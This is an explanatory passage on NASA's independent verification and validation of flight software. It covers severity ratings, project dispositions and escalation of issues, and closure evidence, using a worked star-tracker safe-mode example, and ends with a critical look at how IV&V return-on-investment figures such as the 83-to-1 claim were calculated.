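A project has reasons to want lower ratings. Managers see high-severity issues at milestone reviews, and these issues create extra work. Section 5.5.4 of the directive, listed in NASA's *Software Non-conformance or Defect Management Activity Overview*, also requires the project to assess its own processes when a high-severity defect occurs, to learn why it happened and prevent others like it. An unintended effect is that the project can avoid this assessment by calling the defect moderate, most easily by claiming a workaround.

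IV&V, by contrast, has reasons to rate issues higher. Its analysts cannot order a change, so a high rating is one of the few ways to get an engineer's attention. The program also benefits from a record of serious findings, having recently faced a large proposed budget cut. Ratings can be skewed without dishonesty on either side. An analyst who has spent a week on a failure tends to think about the worst case, while the engineer who designed the backup sensor expects it to work.

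Written criteria help most if the analyst has to state which one the issue meets. The project can check a rating like "Severity 1: loss of vehicle control, because the battery lasts five hours and contacts are eight hours apart," but it can only argue about the wording of "Severity 1: very serious."

A second rater can catch mistakes that the first misses. NASA recommends that software engineers, systems engineers and other project staff help define the severity levels and then help review the ratings. Software assurance staff must also assess whether the project has applied its levels accurately. The second rater should choose a rating before seeing the first rater's, because it is easy to agree with a rating one has already seen.

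The record of changes is the weakest safeguard. NASA's minimum fields include a reason for the disposition but no history of the severity rating, so a project could replace a 1 with a 3 and leave no trace of the original. For FSW-412, a useful entry would give both ratings, the date, the people who agreed to the change and the number of the operators' procedure. It would also state that the procedure takes 30 minutes, that contacts are an hour apart and that the battery lasts five hours. If a later test shows that the battery lasts only one hour, a reader can then see that the issue is a Severity 1 again.

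## Getting a disposition from the project

When the TIM on FSW-412 reaches the project, the project manager has to decide what to do about it. The recorded decision is called a disposition. The project can fix the problem, defer the fix, reject the issue or accept the risk of leaving the software as it is.

### From acknowledgement to decision

Section 3.6.5 of NPR 7150.2D requires the manager to answer but sets no deadline. The handbook page on the rule, NASA's *SWE-179*, suggests one only for small projects, which should acknowledge an issue within one to three business days. The acknowledgement includes a tracking number, a summary and an initial answer of accepted, deferred or rejected. A detailed reply follows by an agreed date. NASA also advises these projects to name one person to deal with IV&V and to meet the analysts every two weeks or monthly.

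Three days is rarely enough time to investigate a TIM, so IV&V should treat the initial answer as provisional. The word "accepted" is also ambiguous. In an initial answer, it presumably means that the project agrees the issue is real, but in the IV&V Program's risk records, an accepted risk is one that managers have decided to tolerate. Someone who sees only "accepted" in a log can't tell whether the project plans to repair the software or fly it unchanged.

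The manager first has to judge whether the issue is valid. If draft D of the requirements already limits the age of star-tracker data, for example, the project can fairly reject the TIM by pointing to the new text.

If the issue is valid, the next step is an impact analysis. NASA recommends involving technical specialists, managers, and staff from procurement, quality assurance, risk management, safety and software assurance in it. They estimate the time and money needed to make the change, test it and repeat earlier tests to check that nothing else has broken. They also consider the effects on other teams, approved documents, performance and safety, and look for alternatives.

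For FSW-412, the obvious fix is to set a maximum age for star-tracker data. The code change takes minutes, but the project must also write a test that uses stale data and rerun its existing safe-mode tests. The fix could also create a new hazard. If the limit were one second, a brief, harmless interruption in the data could make the software abandon a working tracker for a less accurate sensor. Analysis might lead the project to choose 60 seconds instead.

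NASA asks the project to weigh the risks of making the change against those of leaving the issue unresolved. A manager who looks only at the cost of the repair will usually put it off. Once the manager has decided, the record needs to include the reasons, a realistic date and the name of whoever is responsible for the work.

### What makes an answer adequate

NASA asks for a justification when a project defers or rejects an issue, but does not define what makes a justification adequate. The tests in this table are partly inferred from NASA's guidance on defects and risks.

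| Disposition | What an adequate record contains | An evasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The planned change, its owner, its date and the evidence that will show it works | "To be addressed in a future release" |
| Defer | The reason the fix can wait, the software version that will include it and the protection in place until then | "Deferred, low priority" |
| Reject | A requirement, design document or test result showing that the problem does not exist | "Working as designed" |
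| Accept the risk | The full consequence, the reason for taking no further action, the assumptions behind the decision and the name of the person who made it | "Unlikely to occur" |

Rejection is often the right answer, as the withdrawn reports on Goseva-Popstojanova and Tyo's flight mission suggest.

NASA's process for waiving its code complexity limit is a useful model for accepting a risk. The limit for safety-critical components is a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) of 15. If a component exceeds it, the developers must explain why the component needs the higher value and why they can't restructure it. The project manager or a technical approval authority then has to review the case and waive the limit with a recorded rationale. A project that wants to leave an IV&V issue unfixed could similarly explain why the software has to stay as it is and what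 prevents the team from changing it.

### Deferring a fix past launch

Deferral is reasonable when a late change could do more harm than the defect, or when operators can manage the problem until the next software version. NASA's *7.27* calls for an Operations Note for any defect that remains at launch.

Suppose the safe-mode spacecraft has hourly contact with the ground, as in the Severity 3 version of the example. An adequate note might read:

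> After any entry into safe mode, check the time stamp on the star-tracker data at the first contact. If the data is more than 60 seconds old, run procedure OP-17 to find the Sun with the backup sensor. Allow 30 minutes. The battery lasts five hours without sunlight. An operator trained in OP-17 must attend every contact until version 3.2 is installed.

A note reading "monitor star-tracker health" would not specify what operators should do or how long they had to do it. The good version also shows that deferral saves the development team some work but adds to the operations team's, because with 24 contacts a day the mission needs a trained operator on every shift.

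If the spacecraft had contact only once every eight hours, no note could make deferral safe. The project would have to fix the software or give the spacecraft another way to protect itself.

Deferred defects can also be overlooked. NASA's programs typically close a defect record for one flight or software version and open a new record for the next, so the old record may show "closed" while the spacecraft flies with the defect. The agency's recommended status list makes this worse by combining "No Fix" and "Deferred" in one entry, so the status doesn't show whether the project ever intends to repair the software. The new record should therefore link to the old one, and someone should rate the severity again for the new flight.

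### A rejection and IV&V's reply

In the version of the example with eight hours between contacts, the analyst has rated the issue Severity 1. The project answers, "Rejected. The hardware prevents stale data."

She asks which hardware. The engineer points to the tracker's watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the tracker if it stops sending messages. This is a real safeguard, but it covers a different failure. IV&V replies:

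> The watchdog acts only when messages stop, but section 3.5 of the interface document, draft B, shows that they continue after the tracker loses the stars. Please identify another device that blocks the old data, or cover a flight-model tracker's view and show that the data stops or loses its "valid" mark. Either result would remove the basis for this issue as written.

The reply gives the engineer a fairly easy way to prove the analyst wrong. If the covered tracker does go silent, the analyst should withdraw her claim about stale data. She should then check what FSW-412 requires the software to do when it has no data, because the software must still calculate the Sun's direction from the tracker.

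### When the two sides still disagree

If the engineer refuses both requests, the analyst has to escalate the dispute, and the route varies between projects. NASA's *8.53*, which outlines what an IPEP should contain, calls for a description of how IV&V will escalate issues, which milestone reviews it will support and which boards of senior managers it will brief. IV&V should negotiate access to these reviews and boards at the start, because a project has less reason to grant it once there is a dispute.

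At the milestone review, IV&V reports the open Severity 1 issue, assesses whether the project has met the criteria for passing and recommends what to do next. Software assurance staff must also confirm that the project manager responds to IV&V issues and tracks them. If responses are slow, NASA advises the staff to raise this through their own chain of command.

That chain includes the safety Technical Authority, an official outside the project's management who oversees safety on NASA's behalf. If this official and the project manager can't agree, the question goes to the next level of management on both sides.

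Anyone who still believes a decision is wrong can lodge a Formal Dissent. NASA used to call this a "Dissenting Opinion", but its leadership changed the name because the old one implied that an objection might rest on something other than data. A review team also proposed letting each NASA center settle dissents itself. The memo announcing the new name described this as violating the principle that individuals and organisations can take a dissent to higher management. For FSW-412, the data supporting a dissent would be the interface document and, ideally, a test with a covered tracker.

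IV&V cannot stop a launch through any of these routes and can only inform the people who can. NASA says IV&V's work at milestone reviews is meant to help managers decide whether the project has met the criteria and how to proceed. Under *NPD 7120.4E*, a NASA policy directive on managing programs and projects, each project has a Decision Authority, the official who approves its content, cost and schedule. A memorandum records these approvals at each key decision point, where NASA decides whether a project may enter its next phase.

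The current wording of these rules needs checking. NASA lists an expiry date of June 2022 for that directive and August 2026 for NPR 7120.5F, which covers Technical Authority and dissent.

The lack of a veto is consistent with IV&V's limited view of a mission. The analysts know the software well, but a launch decision also has to account for hardware, weather, cost and the consequences of waiting. The Decision Authority could still hear about a software problem only from the people who rejected it, and IV&V's own briefings are the main protection against that.

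### Carrying the issue forward as a risk

A disputed or deferred issue can also continue as a risk. Whitman and Starn explain in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety* that the Program writes a risk when there is an unresolved possibility that the software will not meet expectations. A rejected issue can fit that description if IV&V still has evidence that the software may fail.

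The Program's guidelines, NASA's *S3001* (2017), call this an external risk because it affects the project rather than IV&V's own work. IV&V writes and tracks the risk, and the project is responsible for reducing it. The usual format starts with a condition that is true now, then gives the unwanted event it makes possible, the asset affected and the consequence. For the safe-mode example:

> Given that the star tracker marks old data as valid and FSW-412 sets no age limit, there is a possibility of the software turning the solar panels away from the Sun, adversely impacting the power supply, thereby leading to loss of the spacecraft.

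Before IV&V submits the risk, a review board within the Program asks whether evidence supports the condition and whether anyone can act on it. The record also needs specific, measurable closure criteria. "Project to improve tracker reliability" would not meet this requirement. A better criterion would require the software to turn the panels to the Sun within 10 minutes in each of 20 tests, with the tracker's view covered and the spacecraft model rotating.

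After the project receives a risk, the risk's status in the Program's database shows whether the project is acting on it, has accepted it or has not yet answered. The status "Ext In Dispute" means that the two sides disagree about whether the risk is valid or how to resolve it, so managers can see this without reading the correspondence. Some risks also go to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, but only quarterly, which is too slow for a dispute that arises a few weeks before launch.

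If managers accept the risk, the guidelines require a record of their assumptions and a review at least every quarter to check that these still hold. This matters for FSW-412 because batteries lose capacity with age, so a decision that was sound when the battery lasted five hours may not be six years later. The agency also has special requirements for accepting risks to safety or mission success.

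A drawback of conversion is that a risk score includes likelihood, while a severity rating does not. IV&V scores an external risk by the project's own criteria, or on the Program's grid if the project has no method of ranking risks. On that grid, printed in NASA's *Risk Review Template* (2017), the worst consequence at the lowest likelihood gets a priority of 12 out of 25, while a moderate consequence that is almost certain gets 20. The Program's lowest likelihood band covers everything up to 20 percent, so a one-in-five chance of losing the spacecraft ranks no higher than a one-in-a-million chance.

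A project could therefore agree to convert a Severity 1 issue to a risk and then cite its middling risk score as a reason to do nothing. Keeping the TIM open beside the risk would make this harder. The template also shows the previous score next to the new one, so a reader can see when someone has lowered it. NASA uses the template only for sensitive risks that need restricted access, and analysts enter other risks in the web-based RiskManager Tool.

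### What is known about delayed issues

There appears to be no public account that names a mission that rejected or delayed an IV&V issue and explains the project's reasons and what followed. The closest material is six short lessons in the handbook's guidance on section 3.6.5, five of which describe failures. In one, a team building a ground system misunderstood or ignored IV&V's issues and discovered performance gaps late in integration testing. In another, a project put off fixing critical defects that IV&V had found early, then had to make costly repairs during integration testing.

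These accounts are weak evidence. NASA gives no mission names, dates or costs in any of them. The account of the costly repairs is numbered 723, but elsewhere in the handbook NASA quotes Lesson 723 as a general statement about the benefits of IV&V that doesn't mention a delayed repair. Until someone matches the accounts to the original records, they are best read as illustrations of what could go wrong.

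One of them, number 5451, describes a dispute much like the one over FSW-412. The project believed its corrective actions were sufficient, but IV&V kept marking the risks as unresolved. Work stalled because the two sides had not agreed on what counted as closure.

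## Confirming that an issue can be closed

An issue can be closed only after someone has checked evidence that the project has resolved it or formally accepted its risk. Agreeing early on what evidence is needed can prevent disputes like the one in lesson 5451. NASA advises small projects to settle this in their first detailed reply to IV&V, along with the repair plan. Larger projects have at least as much reason to do so, because more people will have a view on whether the issue can be closed.

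### The check, step by step

Closure criteria describe the evidence that would satisfy IV&V. "Correct FSW-412" is a poor criterion because the project could meet it by writing a new sentence in a document. The criterion proposed for the safe-mode risk, 20 successful tests with the tracker's view covered, is better. The project can budget for those tests, and IV&V can't quietly ask for more afterwards.

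When the project reports that the repair is finished, the analyst needs the changed artifact and its version number, not just an email describing the change. If IV&V negotiated access to the project's document system, she can open the approved file and check whether it matches the copy she received.

She then compares the change with the need stated in the TIM. Suppose the new FSW-412 requires the software to use "current" star-tracker data. The project has changed the sentence that IV&V complained about, but a programmer could still treat any data marked valid as current, which would run the battery down as before. If the TIM lists the same mistake in six places, she has to check all six.

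Analysts may be able to confirm a corrected requirement by reading it, but a code repair usually needs a test. On the Artemis Moon missions, IV&V can run some tests without the developers. Whitman and Starn describe a software-only simulation of the Orion capsule, its rocket and the ground systems. Analysts inject faults into the simulation to test how the combined software responds, so they could also use it to check whether a repair works.

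The analyst also has to check whether the repair has side effects. NASA counts a change as adverse if it could create new hazards, security vulnerabilities or risks, or affect hazards and risks that the project has already resolved.

A repair can undermine IV&V's earlier analysis. IV&V teams record what they have established about a spacecraft in Assurance Conclusions, which NASA says should include the assumptions behind them. Suppose a team concluded that the battery lasts five hours in safe mode, assuming that the backup sensor would be off. If a repair turns the sensor on, the team has to repeat the calculation.

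Linked documents also have to match the repair. NASA names traceability matrices, test reports and the software version description, which lists what a release contains. If a test procedure still checks that the software follows old tracker data, a tester could report the repaired software as faulty, and a programmer could then restore the old behaviour.

The closure record needs the names of the people who agreed, the date, the evidence and the software version it covers. At the end of a project, the IV&V team archives its work for heritage reviews. An analyst on a later mission with the same star tracker could then find out how this mission dealt with stale data.

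All of this would be too much for a missing unit in a table, where one look at the corrected page is enough. Whitman and Starn describe a policy called "Follow-the-Risk", under which IV&V moves its effort elsewhere once the remaining risk in one area is acceptable. Closure checks take up the same analysts' time, so it makes sense to do more checking for more severe issues.

### Who has the authority to close

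Read literally, the "and/or" in NASA's technical procedure IVV 09-1 allows either the project or IV&V to close an issue alone, or both to close it together.

The agency's other documents offer some guidance but don't settle whether IV&V must consent to closure. Section 3.6.5 of NPR 7150.2D requires the project manager to track issues to closure and does not mention IV&V's consent. According to the handbook page on that rule, NASA expects the manager to verify the repair before closing the issue, and to work with IV&V to confirm that the repair answers the analysts' concerns or that the record documents any accepted risk. The page also recommends consensus between the teams, and its examples of closure evidence include approval from both. It advises small projects to get a sign-off email from IV&V for each issue.

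These parts of the handbook are guidance, but NASA's technical standard requires IV&V to ensure that the project addresses the issues. That duty gives analysts a good reason to keep a disputed issue open in their own records, but no control over the project's log.

IV&V's agreement is therefore recommended practice, but the agency-wide rules do not require it for closure. It is unclear how consistently projects seek it. An individual IPEP could require it, since the plan has to describe how the team tracks TIMs to resolution. NASA does not expect the plan's basic agreements to change after approval, so IV&V should ask for a sign-off rule while it is still negotiating the plan.

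If IV&V could veto every closure, a slow or stubborn analyst could hold up the project's records over a small disagreement, and IV&V would have control over accepting risks, which is management's decision. One solution is to give IV&V's signature a different meaning for each outcome. For a repair, it would mean that the evidence shows the problem is gone, while for an accepted risk it would mean only that the record states the consequence accurately, even if the analyst disagrees with the decision. Only IV&V should be able to withdraw an issue, because otherwise a project could clear its list by calling the issues mistakes.

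### Fixed, accepted or withdrawn

The handbook uses several sets of issue states. NASA's recommended fields for defect records include one set, and NASA's page on IV&V issues has four more.

| Where the list appears | States |
|---|---|
| Minimum fields for any defect record | Closed, In Work, No Fix/Deferred |
| Tracking log for small projects | Open, In Progress, Closed |
| Sample log for demonstrating compliance | Open, In Progress, Resolved, Closed |
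| Software assurance records | Accepted, In Work, Closed |
| Suggested metrics for IV&V findings | Open, Closed, Accepted by project |

None of the lists has a state for an issue that IV&V withdrew. But analysts on the flight mission discussed earlier used "Withdrawn" and "Not an Issue", so the states in IV&V's records evidently differ from the handbook's. The official set is probably in IVV 09-4, the management procedure that NASA offers for download, or in each project's IPEP.

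Only the compliance log has separate "Resolved" and "Closed" statuses. NASA doesn't define the difference, but "Resolved" presumably means that the project has finished its work on the issue, and "Closed" that IV&V has also checked that work. Without a "Resolved" status, an unchecked repair has to be recorded as either "In Progress" or "Closed", and a project with a review approaching will prefer "Closed".

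A single total for closed issues also hides what happened to them. Suppose two projects each receive 100 issues and close them all:

| Outcome | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80 | 35 |
| Risk accepted | 5 | 40 |
| Withdrawn by IV&V | 15 | 25 |

Projects A and B can both report a closure rate of 100 percent. Excluding withdrawn issues, however, Project A fixed 80 of 85 problems (94 percent) and Project B fixed 35 of 75 (47 percent). Project B's spacecraft launches with 40 known problems. Each decision to leave a problem unfixed may be sound, especially if the problem is mild, but the official who approves the launch would want to know about all 40.

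Merged counts can also make IV&V look more effective than it is. If the Program had counted every report from that flight mission as a problem found, including the 24 percent with those two labels, it would have overstated the total by about a third.

The record should also give the reason for each withdrawal, so that the Program can distinguish its analysts' mistakes from issues that disappeared when the design changed.

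### How closure goes wrong

A project can mark an issue "Closed" before anyone has changed the software, when its change board has only approved a new requirement and someone has scheduled the work. NASA's examples of closure evidence don't fully prevent this, because they include meeting minutes and change-request records as well as test reports. Minutes show that people agreed to close the issue, but the analyst needs the code or a test of it to confirm that the software changed.

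Unchanged code is harder to spot when the document has been corrected, because the package contains a real change. This can happen when programmers have already built from an earlier draft and nobody tells them about the correction. If the code exists, the closure criteria should cover it. If it doesn't exist yet, closing the issue on the corrected requirement is reasonable, provided the analyst notes that the code must be checked later.

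Problems can also disappear between builds if someone closes the old record and forgets to open a new one. NASA warns that projects may use one tool to manage work and another to track defects, and can lose or misclassify records when moving between builds or launches. Counting the records would catch many of these errors. If a project deferred 12 defects from build 14 and only 11 new records refer back to them, one record is missing.

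Milestone reviews put pressure on projects to close issues. NASA's suggested evidence of compliance includes a review report confirming that the project addressed all IV&V issues before the milestone. NASA also recommends tracking the ratio of open to closed findings as a sign of improvement. Both measures are reasonable, but a project can improve its results on either by closing issues too early.

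Closure dates usually show when a project has rushed to close issues before a review. If a project normally closes five issues a week and then closes 60 in the week before a review, IV&V should recheck every Severity 1 and 2 closure and a random sample of the rest. If 10 of 60 closures are unsound, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them about 86 percent of the time, and finding one is enough to justify a wider check. If only two are unsound, the chance falls to 31 percent, so a clean sample doesn't prove that all the closures were sound.

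Leaving issues open also carries risk. In lesson 1945, another of the handbook's undated accounts, IV&V raised concerns about incomplete code reviews and missing tests. The project never resolved or closed these concerns and later had trouble integrating its software with other systems.

### Two closure packages for FSW-412

In the version of the safe-mode example with eight hours between contacts, the project rejected a Severity 1 issue. The engineer now agrees to cover a flight-model tracker's view, and the tracker keeps sending its last measurement, marked as valid. The project therefore accepts that the issue is real.

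Both sides agree on the repair. The software will ignore star-tracker data more than 60 seconds old and find the Sun with the backup sensor. They adopt the 20 tests as the closure criterion. By this time the programmers have written the safe-mode code, and the current version is build 14. Two weeks later, the project sends IV&V this package:

> FSW-412 now sets a maximum data age of 60 seconds (draft D, approved). The change request is complete. The safe-mode test passed in 20 out of 20 runs on the simulator with the tracker's view blocked. Please close the issue before Friday's milestone review.

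The requirement is right, and the software has passed the agreed number of tests. However, the test log shows that the project tested build 14, and the analyst finds no age check in that build's code.

The software passed because the simulated tracker, unlike the real one, marks its data as invalid when it loses the stars. The software already rejects invalid data under FSW-388, and the programmers had made it switch to the backup sensor whenever it does so. The tests therefore exercised an older safeguard and never presented the software with stale data marked as valid.

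In its guidance on recording verification results, NASA asks projects to assess how the test environment may differ from the operational one and how this affects the results. That assessment should have exposed the problem. IV&V declines to close the issue and asks the project to repeat the tests with the real tracker, on a build that contains the repair.

The next package reaches IV&V after the milestone review, where the issue appeared as an open Severity 1. The analyst checks it and adds her own battery calculation:

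| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changed artifacts | Draft D of the requirements and the code for build 15, which contains the age check |
| Answer to the issue | 20 tests of build 15 with a covered flight-model tracker and different rotation speeds; the panels faced the Sun within 8 minutes every time |
| Side effects | 10 tests with five-second gaps in the data, in which the software kept using the tracker; build 15 also passed the existing safe-mode tests |
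| Earlier analysis | A new battery calculation with the backup sensor on |
| Linked documents | A traceability matrix that links FSW-412 to the new tests, and a corrected simulator |
| Agreement | The names of the project's software lead and the IV&V analyst, the date, and "fixed in build 15" |

The battery holds 500 watt-hours, and the original analysis assumed that the spacecraft used 100 watts in safe mode, so the battery would last five hours. The backup sensor adds 2 watts, which shortens this to about 4 hours 54 minutes (500 ÷ 102). The loss doesn't matter, because the repaired software needs only eight minutes to find the Sun.

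Software that fails in 14 percent of cases would still pass 20 independent tests about 5 percent of the time. The analyst therefore also reads the new code and makes sure the tests cover a range of rotation speeds instead of repeating one easy case.

She then agrees to close the issue. The related risk can close too, since it has the same criterion. If the project later finds a fault in build 15 and goes back to build 14, it will have to reopen both.

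### What NASA publishes about outcomes

NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More*, an announcement of the IV&V Program's fiscal 2022 highlights, reports that the Program "identified, mitigated and closed 26 high priority internal and external risks" affecting 15 projects. Twenty-one of the risks related directly to software assurance. That year the Program worked on missions including Artemis I, the James Webb Space Telescope and the asteroid probe Lucy.

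These figures count risks, so they don't show how many TIMs the projects resolved. They also include internal risks, which NASA's guidelines separate from external risks to a project. Some of the 26 may therefore have concerned, for example, the Program's own staffing or access to documents, and closing those risks would not have changed any flight software directly.

The word "mitigated" suggests that someone acted on the risks rather than just accepting them, but the announcement gives no evidence to support the closures. It also omits how many high-priority risks remained open at the end of the year, so the 26 closures could be nearly all of the Program's serious risks or only a small part of them. The Program was reporting on itself, in an announcement that also promotes its educational work and its contribution to West Virginia's economy.

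NASA may already have the data for a better account of how projects handle IV&V findings, because it recommends that software assurance staff count them by severity, by development phase and by whether they are open, closed or accepted by the project. If the Program published those counts each year, with withdrawn issues listed separately, outsiders could see how many serious problems projects had fixed and how many they had chosen to fly with. Working out how much money the fixes saved would also require an estimate of what each problem would have cost if IV&V had missed it.

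## How the return-on-investment figures were calculated

Advocates of IV&V have long argued that it saves more than it costs, because a mistake is cheaper to correct in a document than in a spacecraft. They usually express this as return on investment (ROI), which is gain minus cost, divided by cost. For IV&V, the gain is money that the project did not have to spend on repairs:

Savings = cost of repairs without IV&V − cost of repairs with IV&V

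ROI = (savings − cost of IV&V) ÷ cost of IV&V

Suppose IV&V costs $2 million and the project spends $1 million fixing the issues. Without IV&V, the project would have found the same problems later and spent $7 million fixing them. The savings are $6 million, and the ROI is 2, or 200 percent.

A project can measure the cost of IV&V and, if its engineers log their hours, the cost of the repairs. Analysts have to estimate what the repairs would have cost without IV&V, usually by multiplying the cost of an early repair by a cost escalation factor. This factor is how many times more a defect costs to fix in a later phase than in the phase where it arose.

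Definitions of ROI also differ. *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation* (Hunt, 2012) describes it as benefit divided by cost, but its formula subtracts the cost from the benefit before dividing. In the example above, the description gives 3 and the formula gives 2. The difference is always 1, which matters far more for a claimed return of 1.5 than for one of 83.

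### NASA's example of 100 bugs

NASA's *ROI Example* uses hypothetical numbers to argue for dynamic analysis, which means testing software by running it. It assumes that each release contains 100 bugs, and that each bug costs $1,000 to fix during testing or $10,000 once the software is in operation. Developers find 75 of the bugs, and independent testers, if the project uses any, find another 15.

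| | No independent testing | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found by developers | 75 | 75 |
| Bugs found by independent testers | 0 | 15 |
| Bugs found in operation | 25 | 10 |
| Total repair cost at $10,000 per bug in operation | $325,000 | $190,000 |
| Total repair cost at $2,000 per bug in operation | $125,000 | $110,000 |

With NASA's factor of 10, independent testing saves $135,000 in the example. The saving falls to $15,000 with a factor of 2, as shown in the last row. A factor of 2 is not extreme. In *Methodology Evaluation*, a presentation from the early 1980s, Page reported that the average cost of correcting an error on projects at NASA's Goddard center often roughly doubled from one phase to the next.

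NASA's text doesn't give the cost of the independent testing, so the ROI can't be calculated from these savings alone. If the testing cost $45,000, the ROI would be 2 with the factor of 10 and about −0.67 with the factor of 2, a loss of two-thirds of the money spent on testing. The savings are proportional to the difference between early and late repair costs. NASA describes the ROI as proportional to that difference too, but the ROI can become negative because the cost of testing stays the same.

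NASA's wording closely resembles an older example that does include this cost. *Investing in Software Testing* (Black, 2000) describes a hypothetical commercial product with 1,000 serious bugs per release. Developers fix 250 of them at $10 each, and customers find the other 750 at $1,000 each, for a total of $752,500. If the company spends $70,000 on testers, they find 350 of those 750, at a repair cost of $100 each. The repair bill drops by $315,000, and the ROI is (315,000 − 70,000) ÷ 70,000, or 350 percent. But if a bug found by a customer cost only $200, twice as much as one found by a tester, the same testing would save $35,000, for an ROI of −50 percent.

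### The claim of 83 to 1

The IV&V Facility made a much larger claim in its annual report for 2006. The report credited IV&V with a "software rework risk reduction benefit" of $1.6 billion in fiscal 2006, according to *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong that quotes the report and reconstructs its arithmetic. That was close to a tenth of NASA's budget.

The calculation starts with the 490 issues that IV&V found in Space Shuttle requirements and the 304 it found in science mission requirements. NASA assumed that a defect costs 200 times as much to fix in the field as in the requirements phase, so it gave each of these issues a weight of 200. It gave smaller weights to issues from later phases.

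| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the requirements issues | 490 + 304 | 794 |
| Weight them | 794 × 200 | 158,800 |
| Add the weighted issues from later phases | 158,800 + 27,705 | 186,505 |
| Divide by the number of issues in all phases | 186,505 ÷ 2,239 | 83 |
| Multiply by IV&V spending in fiscal 2006 | 83 × $19 million | About $1.6 billion |

Requirements issues make up 35 percent of the count but 85 percent of the weighted total, so the result depends mostly on the factor of 200. Halving that factor would reduce the result from 83 to about 48.

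The essay's main objection is that 83 is an average cost escalation factor, the ratio of weighted issues to unweighted issues, and not a ratio of money gained to money spent. If every issue cost $1,000 to fix when IV&V found it, the average repair in the field would have cost $83,000. To convert this factor into savings, NASA needed the amount the projects had spent on the early repairs, but it used the $19 million the Facility had spent on finding issues.

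The estimated savings depend heavily on the missing number, the average cost of an early repair. If it was $100, avoiding the later repairs would have saved about $18 million, less than one year's spending on IV&V. At $1,000 the savings would be $184 million, and at $10,000 they would be $1.8 billion.

NASA's method also produces a larger claimed benefit when IV&V costs more, even if analysts find no more issues. The $19 million covered only staff, and in fiscal 2013 about a third of the Program's spending went to facilities and program operations. If the share was similar in 2006, the full cost of IV&V was about $28 million, and multiplying that by 83 would raise the claimed benefit to $2.3 billion.

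Another problem is that NASA's figure assumes every issue IV&V found would otherwise have stayed hidden until the software was in use. On NASA's scale, a repair in the field costs 200 times as much as one in requirements and 40 times as much as one in design. A requirements issue that the developers caught in design would therefore cost five times as much to fix as in requirements, not 200 times. When the essay assumes that developers would also have caught the other issues one phase later, the ratio falls below 3. Multiplied by $19 million, that would be a benefit of less than $57 million. This calculation does not show how often developers would have caught the issues that soon.

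The dates do not match either. NASA claimed a benefit for fiscal 2006 alone, but the science issues came from 2004 to 2006 and the Shuttle issues from an unspecified period after 1993. An average over several years could still be a fair guide to one year if the mix of issues stayed the same, but the calculation contains no count of the issues found in fiscal 2006.

### How NASA's figure could be defended

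According to the essay, NASA's calculation assumes that finding and fixing an issue each have a meaningful average cost, and that any issue missed at the earliest opportunity is found only in the field. Averages can mislead if a few repairs cost far more than the rest.

Even with all three assumptions, the $1.6 billion figure is right only if the average early repair cost about $8,500 ($19 million divided by 2,239 issues). That would pay for about a month of work by an engineer who costs $100,000 a year. A month is believable because NASA counted only severe issues that impaired a mission objective and had no workaround. To fix one, the project may have to analyse the change, revise several documents and repeat its safe-mode tests.

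IV&V could therefore have saved a large sum over several years, if the factor of 200 is roughly right and the developers would have missed most of the issues. Even then, the claim about fiscal 2006 would be unsupported. The $8,500 figure would also match the true cost of a repair only by coincidence, because it comes from dividing a budget by an unrelated count.

The essay divides the same two numbers to estimate that each issue cost about $9,000 to find, which it describes as rather high. The true cost was probably higher still, because finding those 2,239 issues took several years of funding, not one.

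### Case studies and cost models

Studies of individual projects avoid some of these mistakes, but they also lack cost data. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) examined a Space Shuttle project called Day of Launch I-Load Update. They began with 109 issue reports, discarded nine as irrelevant or invalid, and identified 695 separate errors in the remaining 100. A return calculated per report would therefore differ about sevenfold from one calculated per error. The LessWrong essay describes the opposite case, in which a single repair resolves several issues.

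Neal and colleagues then recorded the phase in which IV&V had found each error. In components with a full set of requirements and design documents for the analysts to review, 88 percent of the errors IV&V found were caught before coding began, compared with 25 percent in the other components. The researchers concluded that IV&V had reduced the project's life-cycle cost.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers had no repair costs in dollars or hours, so they relied on published escalation factors, including a factor of 100 for defects found in operation. They did not rank the errors by severity, and they divided the components into two groups only after seeing that the results fell into two clusters. Any missing documents would also have limited the errors analysts could find. The manager who had led the contractor's IV&V work on the project assigned the reports to phases,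 so he helped judge his own team's results.

McCaugherty later wrote *A Case Study of IV&V Return on Investment* (2000) with Rogers and Martin. Hunt cites it for the statement that IV&V can return 2 to 10 times its cost, in a slide based on a 2008 presentation by the consulting firm KPMG. The slide attributes this range to "several studies" but does not identify the projects or escalation factors behind it, so the range is weak evidence that another mission would see a similar return.

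*Estimating direct return on investment of independent verification and validation* (Dabney, Barber and Ohi, 2004) sets out to measure the direct return, which presumably means savings on repairs rather than benefits such as safety. The 2006 version used COCOMO II, a model that predicts the effort a software project will need from its size and other characteristics. A cost model can supply the estimate of repair costs that the 83:1 calculation lacks. But such a high-level model does not represent the individual steps of development, so it cannot easily show whether IV&V has a higher return during requirements or during coding. Hunt calls these studies interesting but difficult to apply when looking forward, as a manager deciding whether to pay for IV&V must do.

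Even the cost of IV&V is uncertain. Hunt's slide gives 5 to 10 percent of a project's total cost, citing the 2006 study, while Neal and colleagues mention studies that estimate 10 to 15 percent of development cost. Hunt's own calculation uses 30 percent. If IV&V saved $30 million on a $100 million project, its ROI would be 5 if it cost 5 percent of the project total, 1 at 15 percent and zero at 30 percent.

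Goddard's projects spent about 30 percent of their development budgets on system and acceptance testing. Page reasoned that if half of that went on correcting errors, moving the corrections one phase earlier would halve their cost and save 7.5 percent of the development budget. But the independent team in his experiment took about 15 percent of the development effort, so these savings would cover only half its cost before the software went into operation. Lower maintenance costs would have to cover the rest. Page put maintenance at 30 to 100 percent of development cost for longer-lived systems, so it would need to fall by between 7.5 and 25 percent for the team to break even.

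Hunt calculated how many defects IV&V must prevent to pay for itself. He assumed that IV&V costs 30 percent as much as development and that repairing a defect after release costs as much as writing 100 lines of code. For every 1,000 lines, IV&V then costs as much as writing 300 lines, so it breaks even if it prevents three defects. Hunt also assumed that software normally has 7 to 10 defects per 1,000 lines at release. If IV&V caught them all, it would return 2.3 to 3.3 times its cost. If a repair cost only as much as writing 10 lines (an escalation factor of 10 instead of 100), IV&V would have to prevent 30 defects per 1,000 lines, more than the 7 to 10 Hunt assumed.

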